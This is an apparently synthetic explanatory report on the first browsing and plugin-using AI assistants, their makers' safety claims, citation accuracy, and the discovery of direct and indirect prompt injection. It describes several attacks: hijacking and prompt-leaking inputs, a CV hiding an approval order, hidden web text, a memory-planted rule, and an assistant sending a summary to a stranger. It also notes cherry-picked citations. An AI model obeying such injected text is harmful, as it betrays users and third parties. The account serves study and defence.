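# Safety claims for the first web-browsing and plugin-using AI assistants, and the discovery of indirect prompt injection

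## How chatbots came to read web pages and use tools

Between December 2021 and the spring of 2024, AI companies gave chatbots, which until then could only write text, the ability to search the web, call outside services and do small tasks. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is built around a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, connected one of its models to a web browser in a research project at the end of 2021. Microsoft added a web-searching chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within weeks ChatGPT had plugins, third-party services that it could call during a conversation.

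The companies publicly explained why they thought these products were safe. Over the same period, security researchers and hobbyists found that a language model will often follow instructions in whatever text it receives, whoever wrote them. This weakness, called prompt injection, is relevant to many of the companies' explanations.

### One stream of text

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text that plausibly follows. The text it has at a given moment is its context window, which includes the maker's instructions, the user's words, the conversation so far and any material that a program has fetched. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of that feature, states that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text." That text may contain useful instructions, but something else has to act on them.

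The model reaches the web only through an ordinary program wrapped around it. The program scans the model's output for text in an agreed form, such as a search command. It then runs the search and pastes the results into the context window, and the model continues from there. A command that the model writes for the program to carry out is called a tool call.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built an early system, *WebGPT*, by giving GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, a text-only browser and training it to answer questions with references. In one of their examples, a user asks how to train the neighborhood crows to bring gifts. The model writes a search command, and the program sends the words to Bing and pastes in the results. The model then writes a command to open a page called "Gifts From Crows," and the program fetches its text. Next, the model writes a command to quote a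 passage saying that crows and their corvid relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans. The program checks that the passage occurs on the page and saves it with the page's title and address. The model then returns to the search results.

Nakano and colleagues printed the text that the model received at this point. It is a single block containing, in order, the user's question, the saved quotation, a list of the four actions taken so far, the title of the current page, the text of the search results, the number of actions left (96) and a cue for the next action. The program builds a new block for every step, and the model has no other record of what it has done. Once the model writes the command that ends the browsing, the program gives it the question and the saved passages, and the model writes its answer from those.

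Strangers wrote much of that block of text. One of them commented on a blog post about birds in May 2020, and that comment now appears a few lines below the user's question. Headings separate the parts, but the headings are also text in the same sequence.

In the crow example, OpenAI wrote only the headings and the countdown, because the model had already learned the browser's commands from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using it. With ChatGPT's plugins, instructions made up a larger share of the prompt. OpenAI added a list of the enabled plugins and documentation on how to use each one. The model therefore received OpenAI's instructions, the plugin developers' documentation, the user's request and whatever a plugin sent back as one stream of text. A person reading that text could usually work out who had written each part, and the model had to do the same with no other information.

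### Prompt injection before the web

The problem with this arrangement became known before most chatbots could browse the web. By 2022, developers were selling products built on GPT-3, and many of these products combined a fixed instruction from the developer with whatever the customer typed. The British programmer Simon Willison gave a translation service as the simplest example. The developer's instruction asks for a translation into Spanish, the customer types a sentence, and GPT-3 returns it in Spanish.

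In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3 could follow an order in the customer's half of a prompt instead of the developer's instructions. His prompt asked for a translation into French, but the sentence to be translated told the model to drop that task and print a silly phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the developer's half that the text might contain tricks, which the model must ignore. The Decoder reproduced his tweet with the date 12 September, while Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a post of the same date, places it "yesterday"; a time zone difference would explain this.

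Willison's post named the weakness "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program builds a database command by joining its own text to a visitor's, and a malicious visitor types something that the database treats as part of the command. Programs can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately. Willison wanted the same separation for GPT-3, but a reader, Niel Thiart, told him that one OpenAI model already took instructions and input in separate fields and was still open to the attack. Goodside proposed putting the customer's text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, but Brian Mastenbrook found a way around it. Some people suggested using another AI prompt to look for attacks, but Marco Buono wrote an input that also made the detector report nothing wrong.

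Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) quoted a researcher called Glyph on how prompt injection differs from older injection attacks. The fix for the older attacks is to correct a syntax error, but a prompt in plain English has no formal syntax to correct. On 16 September, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" Three years later, in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) wrote that his biggest complaint about the launch of OpenAI's Atlas browser was that the company had said too little about how it was dealing with such attacks.

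Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the instructions of whoever wrote it instead of those from the application or the user. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text in personally, as in Goodside's examples. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce what its maker forbids. But Goodside's silly phrase overrode the instruction of the developer whose product he was imitating, and it broke none of OpenAI's rules.

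Members of the public tried the same thing within days. Remoteli.io, a site listing remote jobs, ran a GPT-3 bot on Twitter that posted cheerful replies to mentions of remote work. On 15 September people began steering it. Its replies included its instructions, which were to take a positive attitude towards remote work, and a promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Ars Technica reported that hundreds of people joined in, and the bot shut down.

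The AI safety startup Preamble found the weakness before Goodside did. Its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's private report to OpenAI to 3 May 2022, four months before Goodside's tweets. The report concerned classification tasks, in which GPT-3 sorts a text into categories. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May. Jon Cefalu, who had made the discovery, also co-wrote *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022) with seven others. That paper, submitted on 5 September, a week before Willison's post, described "a major security vulnerability in the public release of GPT-3."

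Preamble says it released the May report on 22 September. In a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog (2022), stamped late on 23 September, Cefalu said he was making it public "today." The one-day discrepancy does not affect the order of events, and outsiders accepted that Preamble had reported the problem first. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a December article for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) credits Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with making the problem public.

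Until November the evidence was a collection of examples. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) then measured how often attacks succeeded in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, submitted on 17 November. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of sample applications and attacked each with short handwritten inputs, aiming either to make GPT-3 print a phrase chosen by the attacker (goal hijacking) or to make it reveal the application's instructions (prompt leaking). Hijacking succeeded up to 58.6% of the time when the phrase was hostile and 70% when it was harmless. Small changes in wording mattered a good deal, and one extra word raised the leaking rate from 12.1% to 23.6%, their best result for leaking.

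The choice of model mattered even more. Hijacking with a hostile phrase worked 13.8% of the time on text-ada-001, the weakest of the five GPT-3 versions tested, and 58.6% on text-davinci-002, the most capable. Models that are better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow hostile ones. Five models from one family can't establish that, and the success rate did not rise steadily from the weakest to the most capable. Still, the result gave no reason to expect the problem to fade as models improved.

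Prompt injection could do little harm as things stood in September 2022. Willison told Ars Technica that if the only person who sees a tool's output is the person using it, an injection "likely doesn't matter" beyond an embarrassing screenshot. That was a fair judgment about a translation tool, but it depended on the attacker and the user being the same person and on the output being only text on a screen. An assistant that reads web pages takes in text from people other than its user, which makes indirect prompt injection possible, and an assistant with tools can turn its output into actions.

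### From WebGPT to the end of plugins

Assistants acquired both abilities quickly:

- **December 2021.** OpenAI published WebGPT, which OpenAI described as a prototype. Researchers at Facebook had published work on a language model with internet search about six months earlier.
- **February 2023.** Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which put a web-searching chatbot in front of the general public. By 15 February Willison was writing about its hostile replies.
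- **23 March 2023.** OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins and began admitting people from a waiting list. A dozen companies, among them Expedia, Slack and Zapier, had built the first ones, and OpenAI supplied a web browser and a code interpreter of its own. Willison (2023) had a working plugin by the next day.
- **30 March 2023.** Auto-GPT appeared, an open-source autonomous agent: a program that has a model choose and carry out one step after another towards a goal, without a new prompt for each.
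- **12 May 2023.** Browsing and plugins began to reach all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The choice had grown to more than 70 plugins, by an OpenAI tweet that Truly (2023), in *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything*, quoted.
- **3 July 2023.** OpenAI switched browsing off, because the feature could reproduce a page's full text when a user asked for it. Browsing returned on 27 September and left beta on 17 October.
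- **19 March 2024.** OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations, and it ended the existing ones on 9 April, as a notice on its community forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, had announced.

OpenAI replaced plugins with GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that it had introduced in November 2023. KnowTechie quoted the company as saying it closed plugins because users and builders had widely adopted GPTs. OpenAI did not cite prompt injection as a reason for suspending browsing or closing plugins.

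### What counts as a safety claim

In this report, a safety claim is a maker's public statement that a system, or a feature of it, prevents or reduces a named harm. OpenAI made a clear one about ChatGPT's code interpreter when it wrote that it ran the model's code in a sealed-off environment with no internet access, so that the code would not have unintended effects in the real world. This depends on the code having no way to reach the internet, and anyone who gets it to do so has shown that premise to be false.

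OpenAI warned in its plugin announcement that connecting language models to outside tools brings "significant new risks." This warning promises nothing about those risks, so no accident could prove it false. A disclaimer limits what the company is promising. OpenAI used one in May 2023, when it introduced browsing and plugins to its subscribers as "experimental new features, which may change during development." The phrase "with safety as a core principle," from the opening of the plugin announcement, sounds like a claim but can't be tested because it names no harm.

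Some statements are harder to classify as either warnings or safety claims. OpenAI reported that its red-teamers, who test a system by deliberately trying to make it do harm, had found ways for plugins to carry out prompt injection or send fraudulent email "if released without safeguards." The company added that it was using the findings to design measures that "restrict risky plugin behaviors." The first statement alone is a warning, but together the two make a modest safety claim that the safeguards reduce the risk of these harms.

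One successful attack refutes the claim that a feature prevents a harm. Successful attacks alone can't refute the weaker claim that the feature reduces the harm, because testing that claim requires comparing how often attacks succeed with and without the safeguard. Perez and Ribeiro had published rates of roughly this kind for GPT-3 four months before plugins launched, but OpenAI's announcement of plugins didn't include any.

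## Citations as evidence of truth in WebGPT

OpenAI built WebGPT, a browsing prototype from December 2021, to support its answers with quotations from web pages. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI argued that this would make false statements less common, because people can check a claim against a quoted source more easily than they can find out whether it is true. Testing whether false statements became less common requires a comparison, so they compared WebGPT with versions of GPT-3 that had no browser. They also published several objections to their own argument.

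### From question to answer

WebGPT had ten commands. The model could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, scroll down or up, jump to the top, or go back. It could also stop browsing to write an answer, or to skip the question as nonsensical or controversial. The program ignored anything else the model wrote but still counted it towards the limit on actions, which was 100 in the tests. No command could fill in a form, and OpenAI treated this restriction as a safeguard.

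The program saved a passage only if it matched the page, ignoring capitalization and spacing, so the model could not invent a quotation. Browsing stopped when the model ended it, ran out of actions or reached the limit on the total length of its references. If the model had saved at least one passage by then, it wrote an answer and cited the passages by number, in brackets after its statements.

The program did not check the answer in the same way. The model could paraphrase a passage wrongly or cite one that did not support the sentence, and only training made these errors less likely.

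### Training on judgments of support

Almost all of the training questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five." Contractors first answered questions using a version of the browser with buttons, spending about 15 minutes on each. GPT-3 then learned to browse by imitating these demonstrations.

Imitation alone was unlikely to produce a model much better than the contractors, so OpenAI also collected 21,548 comparisons. For each comparison, a contractor read two model-written answers to the same question, each with references, and decided which was better. Before deciding, the contractor was supposed to rate how trustworthy the references were and mark how well they supported each claim, but most of these steps were optional 90% of the time. The instructions put unsupported information first among the factors to weigh in the final decision.

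Contractors judged whether a claim was "supported," meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to research whether the claim was true, which OpenAI thought would be difficult and subjective. Two contractors who compared the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time, where a tie called by one of them counted as half an agreement.

OpenAI then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer by giving each answer a score. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−*d*). That is 50% for equal scores, 73% for a lead of one point and 88% for two.

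OpenAI got its best results by having the largest version of WebGPT write 64 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. Contractors preferred these answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. OpenAI also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to earn higher scores, but it added little to the best-of-64 method, and OpenAI left it out of the main tests.

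### What the tests measured

In the first test, contractors compared WebGPT's answers with answers that the human demonstrators had written using the same browser. Both sets of answers had references, and the contractors followed the same procedure as in training. They preferred WebGPT's answer 56% of the time, with ties counted as half.

The second test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Reddit answers seldom have citations, so OpenAI removed the citations from WebGPT's answers. It hired new contractors, gave them only brief instructions and asked them to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. In a similar comparison, other researchers' best system had been preferred 23% of the time.

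Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% preference over the demonstrators' answers more meaningful than the 69% preference over the forum's. Many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers, and people go there for original explanations, which OpenAI was not trying to produce. Contractors also found it harder to judge accuracy without references. Both figures measure preference, though, and people can prefer an answer because it is clearer or more complete. On factual accuracy alone, WebGPT did about as well as the demonstrators.

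The most direct test of truth was TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. It scores answers separately for truth and informativeness, so "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The best version of WebGPT answered truthfully 75% of the time, and both truthfully and informatively 54% of the time.

The 21-point gap consists of answers that contained nothing false but did not help with the question. The remaining 25% of all answers were false. The 75% is therefore the wrong figure for judging how far to trust an informative answer. At most 79% of the answers were informative (the 54% plus all of the false ones), so at least 68% of informative answers were true. That is still well short of human performance on the same questions.

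A few of the uninformative answers were accidents. WebGPT had learned to write paragraphs, so OpenAI cut its answers to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. This left 74 answers empty, around 3% of the total, which were counted as true. If the best model had a proportionate share of them, they account for about 3 of the 21 points. Without them, about 74% of its answers were true and 56% were both true and informative, so the empty answers hardly change the result. The cut may also have removed the useful part of some longer answers.

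WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures at every size tested. A model can raise its truth score by refusing to answer, and with a prompt that encouraged caution, the largest GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. WebGPT almost always attempted an answer and was still true more often. People scored WebGPT's answers while an automated method scored GPT-3's, but the automated scores closely tracked human ones for models of the GPT-3 family.

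### Three premises

The case for references has three premises:

1. People can judge whether a source supports a claim more easily than whether the claim is true.
2. Training a model on such judgments makes its answers truer.
3. Readers can follow the references and check the answers for themselves.

If all three hold, references should reduce both the number of false statements the model makes and the number that readers believe.

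It is plausibly easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. A claim about medicine or tax law may take an expert to assess, while most people can tell whether a paragraph contains it. Nakano and colleagues add that references make labelers agree more often, but they give no agreement rate for answers without references, so how much they help is unknown. Even with references, their labelers had trouble spotting subtle errors.

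More seriously, a source can support a claim and still be wrong. Given a TruthfulQA question about whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, quoting an unreliable website. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by telling contractors to favor trustworthy sources. It suspected that the training questions, mostly ordinary requests for explanations, had not prepared the model for questions designed to attract bad answers.

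Google and its sister company DeepMind published similar systems within a few months, and neither equated support with truth. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's chatbot of the same name, which drafted a reply and then looked up the claims in it. In one conversation, the draft said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. LaMDA's searches found no support for this, and it replaced the claim with a remark about her flower arranging and a link. Known sources could support 73.2% of its replies that contained claims about the world. Its "citation accuracy" of 65% measures only how often it gave a link when one was needed. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which gave readers more evidence by showing a quotation beside each answer and could only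 quote word for word. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set from ELI5. These figures rose to about 90% and 80% when GopherCite declined to answer the 30% of questions on which it scored worst.

GopherCite also gives the clearest measurement of the gap between support and truth. Raters judged 59.3% of its TruthfulQA answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% were true and informative when judged without the quotation, against the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, quoting a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

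Careless rating explains some of this, and the raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims were not literally true. But Menick and colleagues point to a deeper problem. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a model that must quote a source can find support for the false answer more easily than for the true one. Many other negative facts are also hard to support with a quote. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require listing every president's occupations. In cases like these, requiring a citation can make a model less likely to give the true answer.

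WebGPT's lead over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA is evidence that training on judgments of support makes answers truer, but the two models also differed in other ways. WebGPT had a search engine, which filters out some bad pages before the model sees them, and it had learned from people who were looking for good sources. Nakano and colleagues do not report a TruthfulQA score for WebGPT without the reward model, which would have shown what the comparisons added.

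A smaller experiment suggests that browsing accounted for much of WebGPT's gain in accuracy. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to give short answers to trivia questions, with and without WebGPT's output to draw on. Accuracy was 58.7% without it and 69.5% with it. The WebGPT model used here was trained only on demonstrations, and OpenAI did not use the reward model to choose among its answers.

DeepMind trained GopherCite using a reward model built on judgments of whether the evidence supported the answer, but found no improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA. GopherCite's answers were true 22.4% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the original model without search, although the original was also less informative. The result may differ from WebGPT's because OpenAI's contractors rated the trustworthiness of sources, whereas DeepMind passed documents to its model regardless of where they came from. This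 is only a guess, since the two companies also started from different models.

Training on these judgments could also do harm. The reward model learns what contractors find convincing, and a one-sided selection of quotations can convince someone who never sees the rest of the evidence. A model could cite one study and leave out several that failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references, and expect this to get worse as models become more capable and questions more subjective.

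The WebGPT paper reports early signs of the problem in how the model handled loaded questions. It tested ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, each with a skeptical question, a neutral question and one that assumed the belief was true, such as why the government faked the moon landing. Questions that assumed the belief tended to get inaccurate answers more often, though with only 60 questions the finding is only suggestive. WebGPT still rejected the false beliefs more often than it endorsed them, and larger versions did so more reliably.

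A selection of true statements can also mislead. OpenAI asked WebGPT 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers mentioned America, and only four focused on a particular culture outside America.

Both research groups proposed a remedy called debate, in which one model looks for evidence against a claim that another model has supported. Neither group had built this into its system.

Readers can check WebGPT's citations for themselves, which is an advantage over GPT-3, whose answers came with nothing to check. But this protects them from false answers only if they do check, or at least stay as doubtful as they would have been without the references. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations would instead make readers less doubtful. They wrote that WebGPT's answers "appear more authoritative, partly because of the use of citations," and that people already tend to rely too much on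 automated systems.

Citations can make a model's answers more accurate without reducing how often they mislead readers. Suppose, for example, that 40% of a model's answers are false and readers believe half of those, so 20% of all answers mislead them. Adding citations reduces the false answers to 25%, but it also makes the answers look better researched, so readers now believe 80% of the false ones. The share of answers that mislead readers is still 20%. OpenAI measured how often WebGPT was wrong, but not how often people believed its false answers.

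Recent surveys suggest that most people don't look at the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) described a representative British study that the polling company Ipsos carried out for the AOP, an association of online publishers. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI-written summary at the top and 37% for Google's AI Mode. The AOP has an interest in the subject because publishers lose money when people don't click, and the survey asked only about news links. But people were only saying what they would do, and clicking on a link is not the same as comparing it with the answer, so the share who check may well be lower.

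People may still notice a source's name. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reported that trust in AI answers depends on the news brands they cite. Relying on the brand is sensible if the answer reports the source correctly, but a respected name also makes a misreported claim more believable.

### Citations in search chatbots in 2023

WebGPT was a prototype, but its format soon reached the public. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four products that gave numbered references: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 questions to each, including old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four people compared the answers with the cited pages.

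The audit measured citation recall, the share of sentences about the world that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Both are necessary because a chatbot that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Annotators also rated how useful each answer seemed, from one to five.

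| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. YouChat lowered the first average because it cited very little. In the other three products, citations fully supported an average of 65% of sentences. The standard was strict, since even the statement that the Pope is Catholic needed a source. An unsupported sentence can still be true, and Liu and colleagues stress that they measured whether readers could verify the answers, not whether the answers were true.

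The products with less accurate citations seemed more useful. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96, though with four products this could easily be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues reasonably attribute it to Bing Chat often copying its sources closely. When they asked it whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, so the citations were accurate but the answer was not much help. A chatbot that strays further from its sources can write something more relevant, but with a greater risk that the sources don't support it. Readers who judge an answer by how helpful it seems will not notice when that support is missing.

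### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Citations have since become standard. Liu and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their audit because it had no citations at the time. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and 91.2% of the responses had citations in the text. ChatGPT cited almost 15 sources per response on average, and the others cited seven or eight.

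News organizations have found serious faults in how these products use their work. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news. In the largest study, released that October, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated the same four assistants (European Broadcasting Union, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They assessed 2,709 responses from the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

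The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults in 31% of answers, while 20% had major factual errors. The products differed widely. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* noted that Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, mostly because of poor sourcing. These percentages count whole answers and include missing citations, so they can't be compared with the 2023 figures to see whether citations have improved.

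*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to the question that Liu and colleagues asked. In the study, 14 models searched the web and wrote research reports on 130 questions. A program extracted each cited claim, tried to fetch the linked page, and recorded whether the link worked. Another AI model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts in it.

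The leading companies' models did well on the first two tests. At least 94% of their links worked, and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. This complicates the idea that readers can check claims for themselves, because someone who glances at a linked page will usually find the right subject and has to read closely to notice when the page doesn't support the claim.

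When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of tool calls that two of the models could make from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed as reliable and relevant as before. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. WebGPT used only a few saved passages, so it was less exposed to this problem than a system that reads a hundred pages for one report.

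These support figures are probably somewhat low. A claim failed if the judge was uncertain about it. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, even if it belonged only to the last one. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PwC, checked only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. They tested models available by the spring of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

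Other tests have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. It also reports that the best system on DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

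Citation accuracy ranges from 39% to 94% because the tasks and scoring rules differ as well as the models, so no single figure would mean much. Even in the best result, about one citation in seventeen does not support its claim. A citation is therefore good evidence that a relevant page exists, but much weaker evidence that the sentence it is attached to is true.

These figures don't show whether the sources are right, which was the first objection to WebGPT. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found that no benchmark yet checks every step from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability. In July, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that chatbots were using a sanctioned propaganda outlet as a source. A citation can have a working link to a relevant page that says exactly what the chatbot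 claims, even if the page is propaganda or was written by an attacker for the chatbot to find.

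## What indirect prompt injection is

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions for an AI assistant on a web page, and the assistant follows them after fetching the page while working for a user. This differs from publishing a false page and waiting for an assistant to repeat it, which can mislead users without giving the assistant any instructions.

David C gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An employer uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The candidate has no access to the employer's system and has only written text that the system will process.

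Every case of indirect prompt injection involves an author, an assistant and a user. In this example, the author is the candidate and the user is the employer, who didn't get the honest score they asked for. The harm usually falls on the user, but it can also affect others, such as the other candidates who missed out on the interview.

An indirect prompt injection succeeds when three conditions hold:

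1. Someone other than the user or the application's developer writes text, intending a model to act on it.
2. An assistant takes in that text as material for a task.
3. The model follows the text as an instruction, although neither the user nor the developer has given its author the authority to issue it.

The third condition depends on what the user asked for as well as on the wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send a completed report to a certain address. That request is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user asked for a summary, it is just part of the text to summarize.

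An assistant can follow an injected instruction and still do what the user asked. Chang and colleagues distinguish attacks that disrupt the original task from those that preserve it. If an assistant writes a good summary of a document but also follows an injected instruction to send it to a stranger, the user has less reason to suspect an attack.

### Why retrieved text can work as an instruction

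A model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text. It first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a different design, notes that ordinary models embed instructions and data in the same way. The word "send" therefore has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's web page, and the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data.

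Developers train models to follow instructions because that makes them useful. The online essay *Transformer Architecture Choice for Resisting Prompt Injection and Jail-Breaking Attacks* argues that when everything the model reads shares one context, it is hard to train the model this way without also making it prone to following instructions in the material it is working on.

Models do not follow every instruction they come across. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) collected injections from real websites and tested 13 models on summarizing pages that contained them. The models complied at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the format preserved the page's structure. Most of the injections were crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, so these rates are weak evidence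 of what a skilled attacker could achieve.

Models can often tell data from instructions, but nothing forces them to. If the boundary were enforced, they would never follow instructions an attacker had placed in the data, however cleverly phrased. David C describes the current defenses as attempts to overlay the distinction on a technology that does not distinguish between the two.

### Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and false pages

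Direct prompt injections and jailbreaks come from the user. In an indirect injection, the user is normally the victim and may never see the injected text.

Writers do not always distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of prompt injection in which a user tricks ChatGPT into explaining how to hot-wire a car, which is a jailbreak in the sense used here. The techniques also overlap. Khodayari and colleagues found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the injections they collected, because an outsider trying to take over an assistant can reuse phrases that users have found effective.

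Poisoning happens earlier, while a company is training the model. An attacker who gets harmful examples into the training data changes the model itself, which can affect anyone who uses it. An injection leaves the model unchanged and affects only the assistants that read it. *More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection", compares the attack with backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model. Planting a backdoor requires some control over the model, whereas an injection requires much less technical skill and only a place to put text.

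Long-term memory blurs this difference. Chang and colleagues discuss an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that planted a rule in its memory. The assistant can treat such a rule as trusted guidance in a later session, even though it came from an untrusted source. The model itself is still unchanged, and deleting the memory would remove the rule.

Injection is harder to separate from ordinary falsehood. heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* describes a test in which the *Guardian* asked ChatGPT to summarize websites with hidden content, and ChatGPT used that content in its answers. One site imitated a product review page for a camera. Hidden text on such a page can be an instruction to praise the camera or a fake review that contains no instruction.

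A useful test for injection is whether the text would still work on an assistant that took instructions only from its user and developer. A fake review would still mislead that assistant, because the user asked it to report what reviewers wrote, but an instruction to praise the camera would have no effect. Claims and injected instructions often appear together. Khodayari and colleagues found one website with 541 injections that presented the page as the authoritative source on its subject, which is a claim that may be false, and told models to trust no other source, which is an injected instruction.

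### SQL injection and cross-site scripting

Willison's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection gets the cause right, since both exploit a program that joins trusted and untrusted text. Cross-site scripting is closer to the indirect form in one respect, because the attacker reaches the victim through a website, without any direct contact. The attacker leaves text on the site, for example in a comment, and a later visitor's browser runs part of it as a program.

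The comparison does not extend to the remedy. David C explains that a database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query. Once a developer separates the two, the engine never runs the data as a command. Websites can similarly convert a visitor's text so that a browser displays it instead of running it. Both remedies rely on a formal syntax, which a prompt lacks, and David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection this way.

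Partial protection against prompt injection is less useful than it sounds. In September 2022, Willison pointed out that if a defense against SQL injection worked 99% of the time, someone would eventually find an exception. Testing can't establish that a prompt is safe, because there is always some wording that nobody has tried. He added that developers would have to start again with each new version of a model, since it might interpret the same prompt differently.

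The programs also have different purposes. A name typed into a web form should never act as a database command, so a developer can apply one rule to every name. Assistants are useful partly because they can act on what they read, and a rule against ever doing so would prevent much of the work people want from them. An assistant therefore has to work out how much authority its user meant to give a particular text.

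### Four hard cases

A user asks an assistant to summarize the day's email, and one message is from a client who wants an answer by Friday. The client is writing to the user, so the message doesn't meet the first condition for an injection. An assistant that includes the deadline in its summary has done what the user asked. If it replies to the client without being asked, it makes the mistake that injections exploit, even though there is no attacker.

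Chang and colleagues give the example of an email asking for details of a company's stock market launch, which may be a legitimate request from a colleague or an attack by someone hoping that an assistant will answer it. Whether the message is an injection depends on its author's intention. The assistant can't observe that intention, so it has to rely on the message's source and the user's request.

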